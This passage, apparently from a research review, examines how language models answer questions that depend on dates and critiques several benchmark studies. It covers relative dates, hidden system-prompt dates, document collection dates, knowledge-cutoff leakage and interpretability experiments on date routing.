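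To write the relative phrases, the researchers asked "What year do we have?" and counted back from the answer. The question prompts gave no current date, so a model had to assume the same year again, subtract the right number and recall the fact. If it assumed 2024 instead of 2023, "17 years ago" would mean 2007 instead of 2006, and a grader could mark its answer wrong even if it was correct for 2007.

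They also checked that the models could answer "What year was 5 years ago?" Most of the test required harder subtraction than this, since ArchivalQA covers 1987 to 2007, which is 16 to 36 years before 2023. A model that can do a subtraction on its own may also still get it wrong as a step in answering another question, especially if it doesn't write out its steps.

Wallat and colleagues take the losses as a reason to doubt how far the models understand a fact and its date. The losses are a good reason to put the year in a question, but they are weaker evidence about the stored facts, because mistakes in the arithmetic or in the assumed current year could account for many of them. A version with "17 years before 2023" would help separate these causes, since it requires the subtraction but not the current year. If a model did well on that version and badly on "17 years ago", the likely problem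 would be the year it assumed. Researchers could also supply today's date, though *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that a date in the system prompt can change scores even on questions that don't depend on the date.

*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Sun and colleagues (2025) that replaced the dates in biographies with relative phrases or references to other events. People and most models then ordered the events less accurately. Equal accuracy is therefore a more demanding standard for relative dates than for date position.

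### Asking for the date instead of the name

A reversed question gives the answer and asks for the time. Wallat and colleagues tested this with 10,000 facts from Wikidata, pairing forward questions such as "Who was the American president in 2005?" with reversed ones such as "When was Bush the American president?" They report how many of a model's correct forward answers no longer count if it must also answer the reversed question correctly. The last column shows these losses, recomputed from the printed scores.

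| Model | Forward right | Both right | Printed loss | Recomputed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 3.0% | 55.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15.2% | 6.0% | 60.6% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 12.1% | 3.9% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 23.7% | 9.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% |
| Command R+ | 22.4% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 16.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% |

Rounding explains the small differences, but not Llama's. Any two scores that round to 7.3% and 3.0% give a loss of at least 57.9%, so one of Llama's printed numbers must be wrong. The overall range of 47–68% stays the same.

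The forward and reversed questions require different knowledge. Answering the forward question only requires knowing that 2005 falls somewhere in Bush's presidency. The reversed question requires both ends of the validity period, and many people who know that Bush was president in 2005 couldn't say exactly when he started and finished. Wallat and colleagues conclude that many of the right forward answers didn't come from a sound understanding of the fact's time, but failing the reversed question is usually a separate failure of recall.

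Two answers are inconsistent when they contradict each other. If a model names Bush as president in 2005 and then dates his presidency to 2009–2017, at least one answer is wrong. The model contradicted itself in this way about Corradi, answering first that he played for Fiorentina in 2006 and then that he never played for the club.

A better score would check whether the period in the reversed answer includes the year in the forward question. If that year were 2005, a model that dated Bush's presidency to 2000–2008 would be consistent, even though both dates are off by a year. A period that left out 2005 would contradict the forward answer, and "I don't know" would be a gap in recall. The published losses combine all these cases.

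The results on reversed questions may also include grading errors, because the right answer is a range of years, which a model can write in many ways. Wallat and colleagues report checking the graders by hand for four kinds of task, but reversed questions aren't among them.

### Dating and ordering events

In the dating test, the researchers gave each model a short description of an event and asked when it happened. They took the events from Wikipedia's pages for the years 1750 to 2023 and left out descriptions that mentioned a year. In a separate test, they asked "Did A happen before B?" for 3,000 pairs of events. The models had to answer "True" or "False", so guessing would get about half right. The table shows the share of events that each model dated correctly, then its ordering accuracy for events from the same year and for events up to 100 years apart.

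| Model | Day right | Year right | Order: same year | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 52.8% | 49.9% | 51.6% | 50.8% | 51.6% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 70.5% | 36.3% | 49.4% | 36.8% | 49.4% | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 24.6% | 62.9% | 48.4% | 81.1% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 81.1% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 36.0% | 75.4% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 49.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
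| Command R+ | 38.7% | 75.5% | 52.8% | 50.6% | 54.4% | 57.8% | 64.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 56.3% | 77.0% | 53.5% | 56.9% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% | 86.6% |

Most of the models were fairly good at naming the year. More precise dates were harder, as in TimeStress. Llama's wrong years were mostly close to the right one and tended to be too recent, but the worst was off by more than 300 years. The month scores, not shown here, look less reliable. Jamba got 36.0% of full dates right but only 30.9% of months, although a full date includes the month. The reason could be different samples of events or trouble reading answers that gave only a month and a year.

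The ordering scores have a more serious problem. Gemma 2, Qwen and Jamba each have the same score at 1, 10 and 100 years, and Llama has the same score at 1 and 10. It makes no sense for Qwen to get 81.1% right at those three distances but 57.5% at five years. The study's year-shift test has the same kind of repeats, at 1 and 10 years. All the repeated distances begin with the digit 1, so perhaps a program matched result files by the start of their names and loaded the wrong ones, though this is only a guess. Whatever the cause, these scores can't show how distance affects accuracy. Only Command R+ and GPT-4 have no repeats.

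Their results still support the claim that models order events worse than they date them. Suppose a model dates each event to the right year with probability *p*. It orders a pair correctly when both years are right and guesses otherwise. Its accuracy on events from different years would be

*p*² + (1 − *p*²)/2

This gives an estimate of about 80% for GPT-4 and 79% for Command R+. GPT-4 scored well below its estimate for events up to ten years apart and reached it only when they were about thirty years apart. Command R+ scored only 70.4% even for events a century apart. The estimate is also low, because even a wrong year is often close enough to put events a century apart in the right order.

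The likely reason is that the model had to recall two dates and compare them without writing either down. Newer results fit this explanation. Wongchamcharoen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, had models put facts they already knew into chronological order. GPT-5 made no ordering errors at medium or high reasoning effort, whatever the list length, but at low or minimal effort it did worse as the lists grew longer, as earlier models had. The model was the same, so the extra reasoning before the answer probably made the difference. The poor ordering by models from 2023 and 2024 is therefore a bad guide to what current reasoning models can do.

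### Date formats, calendars and languages

"2023-07-03" and "3 July 2023" name the same day, so switching between them adds no step for a human reader. But a model's tokenizer may split them into different tokens. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested how much this splitting matters.

They started with 750 English questions, 250 each on date arithmetic, time zones and whether an event came before, during or after a date. They translated these into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and native speakers checked the translations. They then wrote every question in four date formats, which brought the total to 15,000. Some formats use the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar, which can add a conversion step.

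They measured how badly a tokenizer breaks up a date with a score from 0 (intact) to 1:

*F* = 0.2 × split + 0.2 × separator + 0.1 × Δ*N* + 0.5 × θ

"Split" is 1 if the tokenizer breaks up a meaningful unit such as the year, and "separator" is 1 if it loses a mark such as a hyphen. Δ*N* reflects the number of extra tokens, and θ measures how far the tokens differ from a sensible division into day, month and year. The weights come from people's ratings of 100 tokenized dates. For example, Gemma 3's tokenizer splits the Hausa date "Oktoba 10, 2034" into "O", "kt", "oba" and single digits, which scores 0.78.

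For the years 1990 to 2024, they also fitted a linear formula to predict the year from the lists of numbers that a model computes internally. If the formula works well, the years lie roughly in order along a line inside the model. They call this *temporal linearity* and measure it with *R*², which is 1 for a perfect prediction.

Fragmentation and linearity predicted accuracy in different languages. On date arithmetic, models that fragmented dates more did much worse in Hausa (a correlation of −0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but hardly worse in English (−0.17). A more linear internal representation of time went with higher accuracy across all three tasks in English (0.77) and Chinese (0.75), but hardly at all in Hausa (0.10). A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models showed the same pattern. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is fragmentation in languages with little training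 text and the internal representation of time in languages with a lot.

That conclusion may be right, but the data leave it uncertain. For every model in the study's table of fragmentation scores, ordinary Gregorian dates are less fragmented in Hausa than in English (0.12 versus 0.23 for GPT-4), so greater fragmentation can't explain why models do worse in Hausa overall. Models may handle fragmented dates less well in a language they have seen little of, or the models with better tokenizers for Hausa may also have had more Hausa training text. The study is correlational, as its authors acknowledge, and includes only two languages with less text, Arabic and Hausa.

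The count of 285,000 answers also overstates the amount of evidence, because fragmentation and linearity vary more between models and languages than between individual answers. Some of the accuracy scores look odd. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 have identical scores in all five languages, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 averages 16.8%, while the 4-billion-parameter version averages 41.5%.

None of the tasks depends mainly on recalling who held an office or where somebody played. Bhatia and colleagues report accuracy by language but not how often a model gave the same answer to one question in all four formats, though their benchmark would be well suited to measuring that. Fragmentation probably matters little when a test moves a plain year within an English question, since "2006" is the same string in both places.

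### Before-and-after questions

A question can also specify a time without a date by naming what came before or after, as in the Linkin Park sentences that Bajpai and colleagues used. A model should complete "Linkin Park released Hybrid Theory just before ___" with *Meteora*.

Their dataset, TEMP-COFAC, covers 66 combinations of a subject and a relation, such as Linkin Park and "released". Each combination has a chronological list of items, such as albums, films or satellites. The lists contain 700 items in total, dated from 1526 to 2022. People compiled the lists and used a paraphrasing tool to write eight sentences asking for the next item and eight asking for the previous one. Filling in the items gives 10,144 sentences.

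*Temporal factuality* measures accuracy as the share of words in the right answer that the model reproduces in an unbroken run, so partly right answers get some credit. *Temporal consistency* measures agreement between the answers to paraphrased questions. *Temporally consistent factuality* is stricter, giving credit only when every paraphrase gets the same answer.

All the paraphrases in one direction require the model to recall the same fact, so a changed answer is better evidence of inconsistency than a failure on a relative or reversed question. This holds only if each sentence has one right answer. The example should specify studio albums, because Linkin Park released a remix album, *Reanimation*, between *Hybrid Theory* and *Meteora*.

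The six open models scored under 4% for factuality when given no examples. Scores sometimes depended on the direction of the question. GPT-J scored 6.9% when asked for the previous item and 0.4% when asked for the next. On a sample of 100 sentences, GPT-4 scored 36% and Claude 3 Opus scored 20%, but the sample was too small to measure consistency.

Bajpai and colleagues also proposed a training method, CoTSeLF. A model first learns from examples to complete the sentences and to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for both:

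*R* = (1 − α)*R*ₜ + α*R*꜀

*R*ₜ is 1 for a correct completion and *R*꜀ is 1 for a correct judgment about a pair of sentences. Otherwise each is 0. The researchers set α to 0.66, which gives more weight to the judgments. The formula does not directly reward giving the same answer to two paraphrases, so a model could learn to recognise paraphrases and still answer them differently.

They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and tested it on subjects and relations it hadn't seen in training. Compared with the best earlier method, CoTSeLF raised consistency from 33.2% to 36.9% and consistent factuality from 2.3% to 4.3%. The paper reports the second gain as a relative increase of 90.4%, but the absolute gain is only two percentage points. Most of the improvement in factuality came from ordinary training on the completion task, which raised it from 5.0% with two worked examples in the prompt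 to 16.9%. CoTSeLF raised it to 18.7%.

The direct follow-up, *Temporal Referential Consistency* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025), changes how the question specifies the time. It pairs "Which employer did Jaroslav Pelikan work for right before January 1949?" with a version that asks for his employer "right before Concordia Seminary". Pelikan joined the seminary that month, so the answer to both is Valparaiso University. The test set has 4,426 such queries.

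Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model they tested, got 36.4% of the event versions right but only 25.4% of the date versions. Its two answers matched on 33.8% of pairs and were both right on 19.2%. Of the questions it got right with the event, it also got about half right with the date; of those it got right with the date, it also got about three-quarters right with the event. When the prompt's examples included written-out reasoning, it got both versions right on 29.0% of pairs.

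The versions differ at least partly in how much a model has to recall. To answer the event version, a model only needs to know the order of Pelikan's jobs, while the date version also requires knowing when he held them. A person could remember that Valparaiso came before Concordia without remembering 1949.

Bajpai and Chakraborty also retested CoTSeLF on Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement was 25.9%, compared with 33.0% after ordinary training on the questions and answers, so the method's earlier advantage did not hold on this model. Their own method, UnTRaP, trains a model to write a reason with each answer. For a date question, the reason mentions the matching event ("he joined Concordia in January 1949, and before Concordia he was at Valparaiso"), and for an event question it mentions the matching date. This raised agreement to 42.6%, but both answers were right on only 13.7% of pairs, so about two-thirds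 of the matching answers were wrong.

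## Dates elsewhere in the prompt

A question's time reference is often not the only date in a prompt. The system prompt may give today's date, each supplied document may carry dates of its own, and a user may ask for an answer "as of 2019". A date can therefore play at least four roles:

- The **time asked about** is the time for which the answer has to be true.
- **Today's date** tells the model when the conversation is taking place, and so what "now" and "last year" mean.
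- A **document date** records when somebody wrote, revised or collected a text in the prompt.
- A **knowledge limit** tells the model to ignore everything that became known after a certain date.

The right answer can depend on the date's role in the prompt. For example, a user might ask, "How many Wimbledon singles titles did Roger Federer win?" He won six between 2003 and 2009, and one each in 2012 and 2017.

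| Role of the date | Words before the question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time asked about | In 2010, | None |
| Today's date | Today is 31 December 2010. | Six |
| Document date | Here is an article from 31 December 2010, which gives his total as six. | Eight |
| Knowledge limit | Use only information from before 2011. | Six |

Treating the date as today's date or as a knowledge limit gives the same answer here, but different answers to "Who won the men's title last year?" If today is 31 December 2010, last year was 2009 and the answer is Federer. If somebody asks in 2026 and sets a knowledge limit of 2010, last year was 2025, and the model can't answer from the information it is allowed to use.

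### Today's date

Many services add the current date to the system prompt without showing it to the user. The standard templates for Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models do this too. *Dating the Model* measures how much that date affects scores on unrelated questions.

The study tested nine open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Only the line "Current date: …" changed between prompts, with dates covering the whole of 2024. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, the gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points and reached 6.1. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the gap averaged 7.8 points and reached 14.4. On programming, it averaged 4.8 points.

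The researchers had GPT-OSS 120B check for questions whose answers depended on the current date, and it found none. Repeating a test with the same date gave identical output, so random sampling doesn't explain the gaps. They also compared changing the date with other irrelevant changes, using Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Relative to the average score, accuracy varied by 0.78% across dates, 0.75% when they shuffled the answer options and 0.61% when they changed how many questions the computer processed together.

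The best-to-worst gaps are larger than the usual difference between two days because they compare the extremes of a whole year. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the gap was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across dates was only about half a point. The study also seems to have run only about a tenth of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, since eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are exact multiples of 1/132. A gap of 14 points would then be about 19 questions.

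Still, half a point is not negligible, because Wallat and colleagues found an average gain of only about one point when they moved the date within a question. Somebody who ran all the date-last questions on one day and all the date-first questions on another could mistake the effect of a hidden date for an effect of word order. A larger set of questions should reduce this risk but wouldn't remove it.

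No date is a good choice across models, either. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as chance would. The model was unsure of most answers that changed. Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to answers that changed.

The researchers also found the effect in GPT-5.1, a closed model. In December 2025, they ran it on the multiple-choice benchmarks for a week with reasoning switched off. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, varied by up to 4 points between days, while two runs on the same day always gave the same score. GPQA has only 198 questions, so 4 points is about eight answers. The study kept the date in one place and one format, so it didn't test whether moving today's date within the prompt would matter.

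### Document dates

A search tool may give a model several versions of the same page, each with more than one date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) studied the collection date, which records when somebody fetched a version. Fetching an old version today doesn't update its content, so this date should not affect the answer.

Each prompt contained a dated question and excerpts from two versions of one Wikipedia page. In one example, the question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025.

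| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Revised | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collected, first arrangement | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collected, second arrangement | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The right answer is the Boston Bruins in both arrangements. Only the two collection dates are swapped, while the question, excerpts and revision dates stay the same. Oh and colleagues ran each arrangement both with the older version first and with the newer version first, then averaged the scores, so document order can't explain the result.

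On 595 pages, labeling the older version with the question's date lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points across five open models. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer for the later date. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. The outdated answer became more common by nearly the same amount, so the models were mostly switching to that answer rather than wording the right one differently.

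The models may have simply picked whichever version contained the same date string as the question, since the question and the collection date both contained "2025-07-16". To test this, Oh and colleagues used a separate set of 128 pages and wrote the question's date in words ("July 16, 2025") while leaving the collection dates as numbers. The same swap still lowered the five models' scores by 31.6 to 53.1 points. The effect therefore doesn't require identical strings, though a model could still be matching the dates by their meaning.

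In other controls, telling the models not to choose by collection date still left losses of 37.9 to 50.8 points. Losses rose to more than 90 points when the companies and people were invented, so the models could not have remembered anything about them.

The losses were large only when the collection dates were close to the question's date. When both dates were months later, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 2.7 points for questions about the later date. Real collection dates can easily be that distant. The researchers themselves fetched the 128 pages between 178 and 755 days after the dates in the questions. The swap shows that a model can use a date for the wrong purpose, but it doesn't measure how often a search product does this.

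Newer and larger models did much better. On the same 128 pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points, and none of these losses was clearly different from zero. Both models reason before they answer, which may help. Switching on reasoning cut the loss for Qwen3.5 35B from 30.1 points to 11.1. But Nemotron 3 Nano, another reasoning model, lost 51.8 points, so reasoning alone isn't enough.

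Exact matching also produced one misleading loss. On the invented records, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points at its low reasoning setting, but 99.6% of its answers included the right name. Most of the answers that no longer matched contained extra text or mentioned both names.

### The current year a model implies

When a prompt gives no date, a model may still treat some year as the present. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, estimated that year from verb tense. After "In 1960 there", the next word should be "was", while after "In 2040 there" it should be "will". They defined the implied current year as the first year *y* for which

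*P*(past tense | *y*) < *P*(present or future tense | *y*)

For 13 base models, this year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. An earlier method, which looks for the period whose text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years.

They also put the tense before the year, in sentences such as "The mood was celebratory in 2015" and "The mood is celebratory in 2015". They calculated the probability of each whole sentence under six models, for every year from 1900 to 2250. They report the same shift from past to present tense around the end of the training data and conclude that the result doesn't depend on the order of year and tense.

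That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of stability. They show the result as curves and don't estimate a year for each model, so we can't tell how closely the two orders agree. The probabilities of both tenses rose towards the end of the training data and fell sharply after it, which could be simply because a model has seen recent years more often than future ones. The method also changed along with the order, from predicting one word to scoring a whole sentence.

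Facts gave a much less clear estimate than tense did. In one test, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". They tested four versions of OLMo 2, an open model with training data up to 2023, and all four preferred the past tense even for events that were still in the future.

In another test, they asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base versions gave the answer that was current in 2023 on 4% of prompts and a real but older answer on 81%. The versions trained to follow instructions gave the current answer on 25% and declined to answer on 54%. A model can therefore imply 2023 through its grammar while giving answers that were current years earlier. Researchers who delete the year from a question can't assume that the model will answer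 for the year its training data ended.

Stating the year in the system prompt only partly solves this, because a model that can repeat the date may still not use it consistently. Van Adrichem and colleagues told models that it was 1900, then 1901, and so on up to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model trained with such prompts repeated the stated year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5 27B always gave the stated year, and its tenses matched it for 53.3% of the years. Most of these years are far from any date a service would supply, so the failure rates exaggerate the problem for ordinary use.

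### Knowledge limits

The question about the postponed Tokyo Olympics from *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* shows how a knowledge limit differs from the time asked about. If the question asks about 2019, the model may use anything it knows to find the original date of 2020, including articles from 2021 that mention it. If the user instead tells the model to use only information from before 2020 and asks when the Games will take place, the answer is still 2020, but the model has to answer as if it had never learned of the postponement.

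The study gave models an instruction of this second kind, saying that their memory ended on 31 December of a certain year. It then tested two additions. In *self-recall*, the model first restates this limit in one sentence. In *question-recall*, it first writes one sentence about relevant facts and their years. The table shows success on questions where a later event had changed the outcome.

| Model | Limit only | Limit and step-by-step reasoning | Limit, self-recall, then question-recall |
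|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Using both recall steps together helped all three models. Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate, perhaps because the model wrote down later facts and then relied on them.

However, some of the expected answers may be wrong. One question is who hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. Equatorial Guinea did, after Morocco lost the tournament over its request for a delay during the Ebola outbreak. With the limit set at the start of 2010, the expected answer is Morocco. But African football's governing body chose Morocco only in January 2011, so that answer also relies on information from after the limit.

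A second test asked whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, given a date limit up to nine years before the event. The right answer was therefore always "No". The two recall steps raised Llama's average success from 72.0% to 89.5%, but a prompt that only made the model say "No" more often would also have raised the score. Ruling that out would require questions about events from before the limit.

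In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often models use information from after a date limit, which they call *leakage*. In one of their four tasks, they told the model to assume a date before an unexpected event, such as a disaster, and asked for the event's exact date. Giving the real date counted as leakage. They first checked that the model could give the date when there was no limit, because otherwise the task could not reveal leakage.

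GPT-4o leaked the date 67.3% of the time when the assumed date was a week before the event, 34.0% when it was a month before and 12.1% when it was a year before. An explicit instruction not to use later information lowered these rates to 38.0%, 9.5% and 3.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaked the date 97.4% of the time at one week, with or without the instruction. Both models are from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

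"Assume today is…" sets the current date but leaves the model to infer that it should also ignore everything that happened later. The question then asks "What was the exact date when…", which implies that the event has already happened. If the event falls after the assumed date, the prompt contradicts itself, and a model that gives the real date may be resolving the contradiction in favour of the question.

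Another problem is that the assumed date in the benchmark's printed example falls after the event. The example sets today's date to 28 January 2012 and asks when the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground, which happened on 13 January, so answering with the date would be correct. The mistake may be only in the example, since Liu and colleagues describe all their assumed dates as earlier than the events.

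### Keeping other dates out of a word-order test

The table lists how to hold each date fixed while testing word order, and how to study its effect separately.

| Date | During the word-order test | To study its own effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time asked about | Use the same year in both versions | Change the year and grade against the new right answer |
| Today's date | Give both versions the same date, or remove it from both | Repeat both versions under several dates |
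| Document dates | Supply no documents, or the same texts and dates in the same order | Swap the dates and keep the question the same |
| Knowledge limit | Leave it out | Add the same limit to both versions |

If today's date stays in the prompt, it should be later than every year in the questions. Otherwise "Who was chancellor in 2010?" could become a question about the future. The published results should include the full prompt, with the date.

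Researchers testing a closed service may be unable to see or remove a date elsewhere in the prompt. In that case, they should send both versions of each question on the same day. Even a shared date could help one word order more than the other by chance, so they should repeat the whole test on several days.

Suppose a model scores 40% on date-last questions on Monday and 42% on date-first questions on Tuesday. The two-point difference could come from the order, the day or both. The researcher can separate them by asking both versions on both days. If the date-last and date-first scores are 40% and 41% on Monday, then 41% and 42% on Tuesday, the order accounts for one point and the day for the other. If putting the date first raised the score only on Tuesday, it would be wrong to report a general effect of word order.

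The wording should also make each date's role clear. "As of 2019" could give the time asked about or set a knowledge limit, whereas "in 2019" is much less likely to be read as a limit. The control that puts the date on a separate line can have the same problem, because a model could read "Year: 2000" as today's date, especially when the line comes before the question and looks like part of the system prompt. "Year asked about: 2000" avoids this and works equally well above or below the question.

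## How a model combines a date with a stored fact

Putting the date first may help because the model has then already read the year when it processes the name. Wallat and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for their small gain, and research on models' internal computations supports parts of it.

They first considered a simpler explanation, that models tend to make better use of the start and end of a long input than of the middle. But in a date-last question the year comes near the end of the input, so this tendency should have favoured those questions.

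### The limited-capacity hypothesis

Their example is "Who was the American president in 2019?", and the argument has four steps.

1. A model gathers what it has stored about a subject at the subject's last token, here "president".
2. That token comes before "2019", so under causal attention the year can't influence what the model gathers there.
3. Without the year, the model has to gather facts about every president at once, and the numbers for one token can't hold them all.
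4. When the model later needs the president for 2019, that fact may be missing, so it answers fewer date-last questions correctly.

If the question starts with "In 2019", the model can gather the facts for that year and leave out the rest.

There is good evidence that models gather facts at the subject's last token, at least for facts that don't change. Wallat and colleagues take this from Meng and colleagues (2022), and Geva and colleagues (2023) gave a similar account of prompts like "The capital of France is". They described the model as first adding attributes of France to the vector at "France", then picking out the attribute needed to complete the prompt at its last token. The Meng and Geva studies both assumed that each subject and relation has a single right answer, so they don't show what happens when the answer depends on the year.

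Because attention is causal, "president" can't draw on a date that comes later in the question. This is true of all six models that Wallat and colleagues tested, including Jamba, which replaces many of its attention layers with a different design that also passes information only forwards.

The limit on capacity is a conjecture, because Wallat and colleagues didn't measure how many presidents the numbers at one token can represent. They considered whether a model gathers only the most recent facts, and rejected the idea because their models did reasonably well on historical questions. But a model could also gather most of the list of presidents without running out of room, in which case moving the date would make little difference.

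The conjecture implies that, if space is short, date-last questions should lose the most accuracy on subjects with many past answers, such as the American presidency, and hardly any on a company that has had two chief executives. Its last step, that date-last questions get fewer right answers, rests on an average difference of about one point, which may be partly chance. Wallat and colleagues say the hypothesis still needs thorough testing.

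### Two routes from the date to the answer

Niwa and colleagues looked inside models to see how a date affects the answer. At each layer, a model represents each token as a set of numbers, called the token's *state*. Each layer applies attention, then a second step, usually called an MLP, that revises each token's state separately.

The study tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on TempLAMA prompts such as "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", each preceded by five completed examples about other subjects, relations and years. For each model, it kept only facts that the model answered correctly for at least two years in which the correct answers differed. The results therefore describe how these models succeed when the date comes first, and provide little evidence about why a model fails.

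Their first method, *attention knockout*, blocks the flow of information from one part of the prompt to another and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. In the Ronaldo prompt, they stopped the tokens of "Cristiano Ronaldo" from receiving anything from "2020", in nine neighbouring layers at a time. This lowered the probability most in the early and middle layers. Blocking information from "2020" to the prompt's last token, "for", had little effect in the early layers but lowered the probability from the middle layers onwards. Blocking it from reaching "played" had much less effect.

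Niwa and colleagues conclude that the date reaches the answer in two ways:

- In the **subject-mediated route**, "2020" changes the state at "Ronaldo", and the last token then draws on that changed state.
- In the **direct route**, the last token draws on "2020" itself.

To find out how the date changes the model's state at the name, they used *activation patching*, which copies a state from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model runs the Ronaldo prompt once with 2010 and once with 2020. Copying the state at "Ronaldo" from the 2020 run into the 2010 run should make the model favour Juventus over Real Madrid, even though the prompt still says 2010.

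In all four models, the copied states raised the score of the answer for the year they were copied from and lowered the score of the answer for the prompt's own year. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. Where a subject had further answers from other years, their scores hardly moved. So the date changes the state at a player's name in a way that favours one of his clubs, rather than making all of them more likely.

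The copied state may have contained only a general signal for 2020, the same for every player. To test this, Niwa and colleagues averaged the difference between two years across other subjects and added that average to the state instead. They also blocked the rest of the prompt from using the date, so the model couldn't find the year elsewhere. The table shows how much of the normal difference between the two years each method restored, and how much of the date's whole effect remained when only the two routes could carry it.

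| Model | Subject's own state for the year | General signal for the year | Date's effect with only the two routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 8% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 8% | 79% |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 10% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24% | −1% | 69% |

The general signal worked at most about a quarter as well as the subject's own state, so most of what the date changes at "Ronaldo" is specific to Ronaldo.

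The direct route, from the year to the last token, works differently. Each attention layer has many parallel units, called *heads*, which can each carry different information. Niwa and colleagues took what the heads carried from the year to the last token in one run and added it to the other run. This restored 37–49% of the difference between the two answers, but only 1% or less when they held the MLPs at the last token fixed. The last token therefore receives a signal about the year that doesn't yet favour any club, and MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for Juventus.

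### How the routes combine

To measure each route's contribution, Niwa and colleagues blocked every later token from using the year, then restored access for the name, the last token or both. They scored each condition by its margin, which for the 2020 prompt would be

margin = score(Juventus) − score(Real Madrid)

The scores here are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. A route's gain is the rise in the margin when it alone is open. The two gains roughly add up:

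gain(name only) + gain(last token only) ≈ gain(both)

The sum was within 5% of the combined gain in three models and 7% below it in the DeepSeek model. The shortfall in the table's last column comes from other tokens, which can also draw on the year in the unmodified model.

Both routes raised the margin in 73–82% of the prompts where at least one did, or 42–66% when only increases above a small threshold counted. The subject-mediated route supplied 64–75% of the summed gains for positions such as political offices, but only 20–46% for sports teams. The facts that relied more on each route were largely the same across models, which suggests that the balance depends on some property of the facts themselves.

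The routes also didn't compensate for each other. When Niwa and colleagues replaced the states at the name with ones that contained no date information, the direct route's contribution stayed about the same.

These interventions take about 150 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, which is one reason the experiments didn't include larger models. It is unknown whether the same two routes exist in the largest current systems.

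### What changes when the date comes last

In "Which team did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2020?", the name comes before the year, so the year can't change the model's internal state at the name. Putting the date last rules out the subject-mediated route. The direct route is still possible because the model can use both the name and the year at the last token.

It would be easy to conclude that date-last questions must be much harder, especially about offices, where the closed route supplied most of the gain. But a smaller margin doesn't have to change the answer. Suppose that without the year a model scores Real Madrid one point above Juventus, and that the routes add two points and one and a half points to the margin for Juventus. The margins are then:

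| Open routes | Margin for Juventus |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| Subject-mediated only | 1.0 |
| Direct only | 0.5 |
| Both | 2.5 |

The model answers Juventus with either route alone or with both. If the direct route added only 0.8 points, blocking the other route would leave a margin of −0.2, and the model would switch to Real Madrid. Losing a route would therefore matter mostly for facts that a model gets right by a small margin, which could explain why such a large change in the computation has little effect on accuracy.

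When a question puts the date last, the model may also be able to combine the person and the year at the date's tokens. The tokens of "2020" then come after "Cristiano Ronaldo", so they can draw on the name, which they can't do in a date-first prompt. The model could then pass the result to the last token. The experiments by Niwa and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because the year always came before the name.

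Their unfinished English sentences didn't allow the reverse order without unusual wording. Complete questions would allow it, as long as the analysis covers the whole question and the start of the answer. So would a language such as Japanese, where a time phrase can come before or after the subject.

The two routes are consistent with the finding that date-first questions do slightly better, but they don't establish the cause or confirm the limited-capacity hypothesis. Patching showed that a date before the name makes the state at the name specific to one year. It didn't show that the state lacks room for the other years' facts when no date comes before the name. One could test this by taking the state at the name from a date-last question and checking which of the subject's past answers it favours, for subjects with few past answers and for subjects with many.

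A simpler test needs only written answers. If closing the subject-mediated route causes the position effect, moving the date to the front should help more with questions about offices than with questions about sports teams. Wallat and colleagues tested position on general news questions, which don't allow this comparison.

### Evidence that the name's state ignores the date

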